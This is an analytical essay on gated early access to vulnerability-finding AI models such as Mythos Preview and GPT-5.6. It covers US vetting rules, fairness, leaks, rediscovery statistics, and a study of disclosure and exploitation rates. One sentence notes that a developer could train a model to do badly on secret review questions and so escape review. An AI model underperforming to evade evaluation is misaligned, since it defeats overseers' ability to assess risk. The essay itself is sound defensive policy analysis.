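OpenAI also delayed the open release of GPT-5.6, which it had planned for 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described this as voluntary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration then gave the company a "green light", and the public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

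### The rules now

No published federal rule requires an American developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the framework was expected to cover confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property during the government's early access. Nobody outside the process knew which partners would qualify or whether foreign governments could.

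The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report one exemption, for cheaper open models. The exemption spares small developers the paperwork, but models that attackers can use without restriction may go unvetted, though a review after release could not recall them anyway.

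The public has also lost a source of independent results. Officials told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order takes effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

In practice, a developer that refuses a request risks the treatment Anthropic got in June. This is why the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That description fits June and July well, but it is less clear that it fits later releases, since OpenAI delayed Astra under its own safety policy and the government may have had little to add.

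The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access and Daybreak | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses participants | Anthropic, increasingly with the government | OpenAI, from those who apply | The developer and the government |
| What participants may do | Defend critical software | Authorised security work, with exploit testing in Red | Strengthen cyber security; details unpublished |
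| How use is monitored | Traffic kept for 30 days | Monitoring, signed declarations and secure logins | Unpublished |
| How access widens | In selected groups, then through security products | Through further checks and higher tiers | By agreement, case by case |
| What ends the restriction | Good enough safeguards | OpenAI's judgement of its safeguards, and in June the government's consent | The review takes up to 30 days, but the partners' turn has no published limit |

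Both companies wait mainly for safeguards that make public use safe enough before they end a restriction. Neither has tied the end to how many flaws defenders have repaired. Waiting for safeguards works if they hold, but a head start is meant to give defenders time to patch, and a release date set on other grounds may come long before a hospital has installed its patches. Anthropic could, for example, publish the share of serious flaws that partners have patched and delay wider access to the riskiest abilities until that share reaches a target. The target would have to exclude equipment that nobody can patch, or the restriction would never end.

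### Who waits longest

The most common objection to these programmes is that they first help organisations that already have strong security. Apple and Microsoft had large security teams before Glasswing, and every outside launch partner was based in the United States. A volunteer maintainer, a rural hospital or a water company in a poor country needed help more. The water company was unlikely to be among the roughly 200 organisations Anthropic had admitted by June.

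Anthropic replies that its partners' software protects people far beyond the partners. This is true for flaws in widely used products. A clinic in Kenya that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw, if the clinic installs the update. But Microsoft won't fix the clinic's badly configured server or a records program written by a local firm. Anthropic says it intends to expand much further abroad, although the June directive showed that its own government can stop it.

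OpenAI's open applications address more of the objection, since independent researchers can apply without an invitation. The company has also tried to help organisations with weak security through their suppliers. *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber and Expands TAC Program* (2026) describes how it extended Trusted Access to security companies that look after local hospitals, schools and water systems. An application form still favours people who know the programme exists and can explain their work in security terms.

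Critics also object to private companies making choices with national consequences. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners, and customers of other banks had no say in that choice. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism and wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a law with clear and fair procedures that applies equally to all frontier developers.

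Having the government choose the partners doesn't solve the problem if it chooses in secret. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually wants much less regulation than the Center does, also objects that outsiders can't see the criteria or the list of partners.

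Smaller developers also have a commercial complaint. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read the rules are big and that open-source developers were largely left out. Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI.

The White House says it isn't "in the business of picking winners and losers". It has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and escape review. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for becoming a trusted partner, which a hospital supplier would need to know to qualify.

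### Profiting from scarcity

A developer that restricts access to a model can charge more for it and make it harder for customers to leave. Anthropic sells both Mythos 5, which finds flaws, and Claude Security, which helps repair them. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of Glasswing's launch partners, sell security products and got months of practice that smaller competitors did not.

Anthropic partly addresses this conflict of interest by giving out credits, charging only the normal token price for Mythos 5 in Claude Security, and inviting other security companies to ask for access. But the credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they get defenders used to its tools. None of this shows that Anthropic restricted the model to make money, and selling it to everyone in April might well have earned more. The conflict will become more serious if a restriction continues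 after comparable models are freely available, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to review the restriction.

### Leaks

In 2026, the press reported that people outside Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview without permission. Even a programme with about 50 carefully chosen members could not guarantee that only they used the model. Critics conclude that such restrictions inconvenience honest people more than determined attackers.

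The conclusion is too strong, because a borrowed login does much less lasting harm than stolen weights. Security requirements, stored traffic and physical keys also make a login harder to borrow or its misuse quicker to detect. These measures work less well against an approved team member who misuses the model, since that person's requests may look much like a colleague's.

Products that return only a patch or an alert reduce this risk further, because most users never prompt the model. But a list of unpatched flaws in a popular open-source library would be as useful to a thief as to the library's maintainers, so providers have to protect the reports as carefully as the model.

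### From rationing to equipping

Vetting organisations one at a time won't reach the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic thinks need help. If each check takes ten hours of staff time, checking 100,000 organisations would take a million hours, or about 500 people working for a year. If 500 security companies each look after 200 organisations, checking the companies instead would take only 5,000 hours. Organisations such as hospitals then wouldn't have to apply for a model, learn to use it or keep it secure.

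The June order tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, and sets up a clearinghouse where companies and the government can coordinate fixes for flaws. IAPS had already suggested that a government or developer could test weak organisations' defences for them. Anthropic says it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

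Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund pays for patching widely used open-source projects, automating that work so other projects can copy it, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. These are good priorities, and Anthropic is starting with a few large grants to learn what works. But the fund gives credits, which can't pay a maintainer's salary. The $4 million Anthropic gave in cash would employ 40 people for one year at $100,000 each.

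Organisations with weak security need people as well as tools. A rural hospital with a free scanner still needs someone who can restart a server without interrupting surgery. The White House's fact sheet mentions finding money for AI security and hiring more federal cyber staff, but specifies no sum for hospitals or utilities. The plan would be more convincing with a budget for outside firms to install patches and answer alerts at night.

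Relying on such firms creates a risk, because an attacker who breaks into one that manages 200 hospitals may be able to reach all of them. The firms would therefore need stricter security than most of their customers have ever had.

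## Whether early access has changed the balance

Fixing a flaw hinders attackers only if they would otherwise have found it. Suppose the maker of the hospital records program fixes 100 flaws during its head start. If attackers would have found 40 of them over the next year, the fixes close 40 ways into hospitals, but if they would have found only two, nearly all the work was wasted. Counting repairs therefore isn't enough to show whether early access has changed the balance. We also need to know how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders, and who finds them first.

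### How often two people find the same flaw

Security researchers have argued about rediscovery for more than twenty years. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that hunting for flaws did any measurable good. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw and break into the computers of people who haven't installed it. Rescorla calls the cost of these break-ins C_pub. If attackers find the flaw first, they also use it in secret for a while, which adds a further cost, C_priv. Publishing a fix therefore lowers the expected cost only if

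p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw anyway. If the break-ins after publication cost $10 million and the secret ones $2 million, p has to be above 83%. If faster updates cut the first figure to $1 million, p only has to be above 33%.

Rescorla couldn't measure p directly, so he looked for signs that people were using up the supply of flaws. If they were, reports of flaws in an old program should become rarer, and two people would be more likely to find the same flaw. Records up to 2003 for programs such as Windows NT 4.0 showed no clear decline in reports. Even under assumptions that favoured flaw-hunting, finding half of the remaining flaws took two and a half to three and a half years.

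The estimate assumes that people find flaws in random order. Rescorla noted that if everyone found them in the same order, somebody else would soon find any flaw that one person kept quiet about. A critic objected that experienced people do think alike, and Rescorla (2004) acknowledged in the email exchange that rediscovery was an open question.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested whether the supply of flaws runs down in the operating system OpenBSD. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been in the code from the start. Reports of these old flaws did become rarer, but slowly, and the typical one lasted at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox, and found that both became more secure. So the supply does run down, but it was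 a long way from running out, since models have now found flaws in OpenBSD that are more than twenty years old.

Counting duplicate reports is a more direct way to measure how often people independently find the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that at least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first. The true rate is probably higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw that already has a patch.

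RAND's 2017 study of a small private collection of zero-days gave a much lower figure. According to Herr and colleagues, it found that outsiders rediscovered 5.76% of the flaws within a year and under 1% within 90 days. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes RAND's estimate that a zero-day stays out of public view for 6.9 years on average. The slides for *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017) give two possible explanations. There may be so many flaws that fixing one adds little protection, or flaws may be so hard to find that nobody else is likely to find the same one. Either would weaken the case for a policy of fixing flaws before attackers reach them.

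The two studies differ so much largely because one counts flaws that well-meaning people report and the other follows flaws that somebody kept secret. Neither measures how often a criminal already knows about a flaw that a defender has just found, which is what matters most for early access.

### When everyone searches with similar models

In the spring of 2026, open-source maintainers returned to the question in a mailing-list discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). One of them described what happens when someone else finds a flaw that a maintainer is keeping secret while preparing the fix. A defender would send the maintainer a duplicate report, but an attacker would start exploiting the flaw while it was still secret.

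Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were submitting the same flaws before anyone had published them. Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in the file-sharing program Samba are now reported more than once. The kernel developers decided to treat AI-found flaws as public from the start because of similar experience.

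A duplicate rate of one third is well above the older studies' 12.7%, but the comparison is rough. The higher figure is one developer's impression of one program, and duplicates would have become more common anyway if more people were searching. If attackers' searches overlap with defenders' as much as defenders' overlap with one another, fixing 100 flaws now pre-empts about 33 discoveries instead of 13. A head start is therefore more valuable than the older studies suggest, but leaving a known flaw unfixed is also more dangerous, so defenders need to spend the extra time on repairs.

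The overlap is probably largest for the easier flaws. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran 300 repeated scans of the same JavaScript code. The models consistently found the flaws on the reference list, but their other reports varied a lot from run to run. Some of those reports may have been false alarms, but if the real ones vary in the same way, an attacker who runs the same model again may still find a flaw the defender's run missed.

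### Who reaches the shared flaws first

The ten-flaw model from earlier assumed that a flaw was useless to the attacker once the defender had found it. In reality the two sides race. Let r be the chance that, when both find a flaw, the attacker uses it before the patch arrives. If the attacker finds each flaw with probability a and the defender with probability d, each flaw is usable with probability

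a(1 − d) + adr

When each side finds 90% of the flaws, the attacker alone finds 9% and both sides find the same 81%. If the attacker wins half the races over the flaws both find, each flaw is usable with probability 0.09 + 0.405, or 49.5%, and the chance of at least one usable flaw in ten is about 99.9%. If the attacker wins only one race in twenty, that chance falls to 75%.

| Share of flaws each side finds | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 |
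|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | 46% | 99.9% |

In the last column, the attacker's chance never falls as both sides get better at searching. When both sides find the same share s of flaws, each flaw is usable with probability s − (1 − r)s², which is highest at s = 1/(2(1 − r)). Once r reaches one half, that peak is at or beyond s = 100%, so better searching by both sides helps only the attacker. The defensive phase of offensive-then-defensive scaling therefore depends on defenders winning most of the races.

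Early access lowers r, but slow installation raises it. In the earlier example, full protection took 47 days for the browser and 210 days for the hospital records program. Suppose attackers, once they have a comparable model, find the shared flaws at a steady rate over 120 days. If both sides start on the same day, attackers win about 39% of the races over the browser and all of the races over the hospital program. If defenders have a 150-day head start, attackers win none of the browser races and 50% of the hospital ones.

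When both sides find 90% of the flaws, the chance of a usable flaw in the browser falls from 99.5% to 61%, but for the hospitals it stays above 99%. The expected number of usable flaws for the hospitals falls from nine to about five, which helps little if attackers need only one to steal everything.

Landolt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their model of weekly rounds, in which defenders' losses depend on the gap between the two sides' AI, not on how capable the AI is. Releasing a model to defenders first was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95% of the cases they simulated, though those cases rely on the same simulated experts as their other results.

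### Thirteen firms with access

Project Glasswing allowed a test on real software, because some firms had Mythos Preview and others could not get it. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used public records of 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. The study compares 13 firms that had access (the launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

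The method, difference-in-differences, assumes that disclosures at the firms with access would otherwise have grown at the same rate as those at the Chinese firms. If disclosures rose by half at the Chinese firms and tripled at the firms with access, the estimated effect of access would be a doubling. Chinese firms are an odd comparison group, since many of their disclosed flaws are in cheap routers, but they are useful because they never had the model. Other firms may have gained access without it being public, since Anthropic didn't name the organisations it added in June. Oracle, for instance, went from 67 disclosed flaws a month in April and May to 719 a month over the summer, and Mosk couldn't tell whether it had gained access.

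Over the six months after the launch, firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of the 29 they had been publishing. The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Mosk reports some of these estimates as logarithms, converted here to percentages:

| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
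| All 267 Chinese firms, to September 2026 | About 120% |
| The 27 best-known Chinese firms | About 90% |
| All Chinese firms, allowing for a separate rise from February | About 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, to May 2026 | About 40% |
| A pretend launch in April 2025 | No effect |

The February row accounts for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that month and was also unavailable to Chinese firms. It may overstate Opus's effect, since Glasswing's partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. The comparison with firms outside China covers only two months of access, before the largest increases. All the real comparisons show a rise, so access probably helped firms find more flaws, but "more than doubled" is near the top of the plausible estimates.

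The gains were also uneven. Microsoft's count rose from about 100 flaws a month before the launch to 592 over the summer, and Google's rose from 70 to 671, while the Linux Foundation's barely changed.

Most of the increase doesn't seem to have come from minor flaws. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and flaws that an attacker could use over the internet without a password roughly doubled. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those that a test can confirm. That is encouraging, because Anthropic's own open-source list is weighted heavily towards memory errors, which automatic tests can confirm.

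Mosk also checked whether firms were just publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the flaws were newly discovered. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about four per firm each month to 32.

Repair didn't slow down, at least for the flaws Mosk could see. Firms with early access fixed flaws reported to them by an outside programme, the Zero Day Initiative, as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, which pass other people's fixes on to users, still took a median of one day.

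But a flaw awaiting a patch usually isn't in the public record yet. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. The study therefore shows that published flaws were being patched promptly, but there could still be a large and growing backlog of unpublished ones.

### A smaller share and a flat count

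Early access is meant to reduce attacks as well as help firms find and fix more flaws. To measure attacks, Mosk used two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from the US government's cyber defence agency and a larger one from the security firm VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms.

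The share of published flaws that attackers exploit within three months can fall without anyone becoming safer, because it also falls when firms publish more flaws. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.9%. If the firms publish two thirds more flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.1%.

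Adding hundreds of flaws that models find by reading code will lower the share of recorded vulnerabilities that are zero-days, even if attackers are as busy as ever. People often discover a zero-day because they notice an attack, whereas the flaws that models find this way usually have not been used in one.

So the number of exploited flaws is a better guide, and it did not change detectably. For this count, Mosk compares the Glasswing firms with the 26 large firms outside China, because attacks on Chinese products become known much later (a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the same day for Glasswing firms). The evidence after the launch covers only flaws published in April and May.

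The "did not change" finding is also less precise than it sounds. Mosk's standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%, so this test probably could not show whether early access had prevented many attacks or none.

The flat count is partly good news, because attackers had more to work with and exploitation did not detectably increase. A widely used system for predicting exploitation rated the extra flaws just as dangerous as earlier ones, and the number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding targets. If so, the extra disclosures did little harm in these months, but AI that does more of the attackers' work could increase their capacity.

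The fall in the exploited share is weaker evidence that defenders found flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used. If they did, the number of zero-days should fall, but so far there has been no detectable drop. It may be too early to tell, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used that summer before the launch, and the Glasswing firms have only about four a month. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive, not established.

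### What the comparison leaves out

Anthropic chose some of the largest and best-staffed software makers in the world for early access, so Microsoft might have pulled ahead of a Chinese router maker in 2026 even without Mythos Preview. The stable trend before the launch and the lack of an effect at a pretend launch date make this less likely, but neither rules out another change that affected large American firms that spring.

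China also has different disclosure rules, which require firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and bar them from sharing the details with most organisations abroad. If the government had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and access would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of this, as Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch and independent researchers received credit for more of them. However, the data would not show flaws that never reached any public record.

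The largest gap in Mosk's data is that they show when a maker published a fix but not when anyone installed it. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about d in the model but very little about r. Two hospitals that use the same program look identical in the data, even if one installed the patch within a week and the other still hasn't installed it.

### Where researchers and attackers go next

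Glasswing also affected people who had no access. Many independent researchers earn money by reporting flaws to large firms, which now had a model searching the same code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected from a comparison with researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many as expected in code from other firms outside China. They were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

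Established researchers' move away from Glasswing code could spread the benefit of early access to firms that didn't get it. For researchers who had mostly worked on that code, though, the drop is only about one flaw every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. Meanwhile, outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of newcomers who had received no credit in 2024 and may have used AI tools of their own.

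Attackers can also switch targets. If browsers and operating systems get harder to break into, criminals may turn to a small company's records program, just as gangs may turn to clinics when banks are better protected. Mosk's method can't distinguish this from real prevention. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws a month in each of two groups of firms, one with access and one without, and then shift two attacks from the first group to the second. The counts become eight and twelve, so access appears to have cut attacks by a third relative to the other group, although the total is still 20.

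The researchers' move has the opposite effect on the comparison. When they find more flaws in other firms' products, disclosures for those products rise, which makes the benefit of access look smaller than it was.

### Disclosures and attacks across the industry

Figures from other groups confirm the surge in discovery. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 disclosures, mostly because of AI. Both figures cover known flaws, and a rise can mean that software is getting safer or that it was less safe than people thought.

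Exploitation has grown much more slowly than disclosure. According to The Next Web, VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited to published flaws therefore fell by about a quarter. Half of the January–June period came before Glasswing's launch, so these figures are weak evidence for or against an effect of early access.

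VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. CyberScoop reports that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. This is evidence against the fear that AI mainly finds flaws attackers want. It doesn't measure how often attackers find flaws with AI, because they don't disclose which tools they used. The sample also misses most of Glasswing's findings. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that only 126 of more than 23,000 had become entries in the public catalogue.

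### When a patch shows attackers where to look

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, so a patch that protects users who install it quickly can endanger those who install it late. Suppose a software maker patches 100 flaws, ten of which attackers would have found on their own. Someone whose browser updates overnight is protected from all ten. If a hospital takes four months to update, attackers can use the patches to learn about all 100 flaws while its systems are still vulnerable. If they turn more than ten of those flaws into attacks, the hospital is worse off during those months than if the flaws had not been patched.

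So far, attackers seem to turn far fewer flaws into attacks. Before the launch, about 3% of the Glasswing firms' flaws had public exploit code within three months. Of the flaws these firms published in the launch period, Mosk found only five that attackers first exploited in the 90 days after publication. Not every attack becomes known, and attackers' tools are improving quickly, but for now the evidence doesn't support holding back fixes to keep attackers from studying them. The case for holding back is even weaker if attackers would soon have found a third of the flaws anyway.

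Bagnall argues that developers still need to coordinate their fixes because models make it easier to work back from a patch to an attack, even if keeping a flaw secret for months has become pointless. If five products contain the same faulty code and one publishes its patch a month before the others, attackers have a month to use it against the other four. Rescorla's inequality also still applies. Automatic updates install fixes faster, which reduces the harm from publication, so finding a flaw does more good.

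### Prices as an earlier sign

Attack counts may take years to show whether early access worked, and they don't measure the balance, which is a ratio of costs. The price of exploits might show a change sooner. But *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), RAND's announcement of its zero-day study, explains that the price depends mostly on an exploit's value and scarcity, not on the labour of making it.

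If Glasswing is removing flaws that attackers would have used, exploits for the participating firms' products should become more expensive relative to exploits for other software. A higher price could also mean that more spies are bidding, so it would help to know how many exploits are being sold. Falling prices would probably mean that attackers are finding new flaws faster than defenders are fixing old ones.
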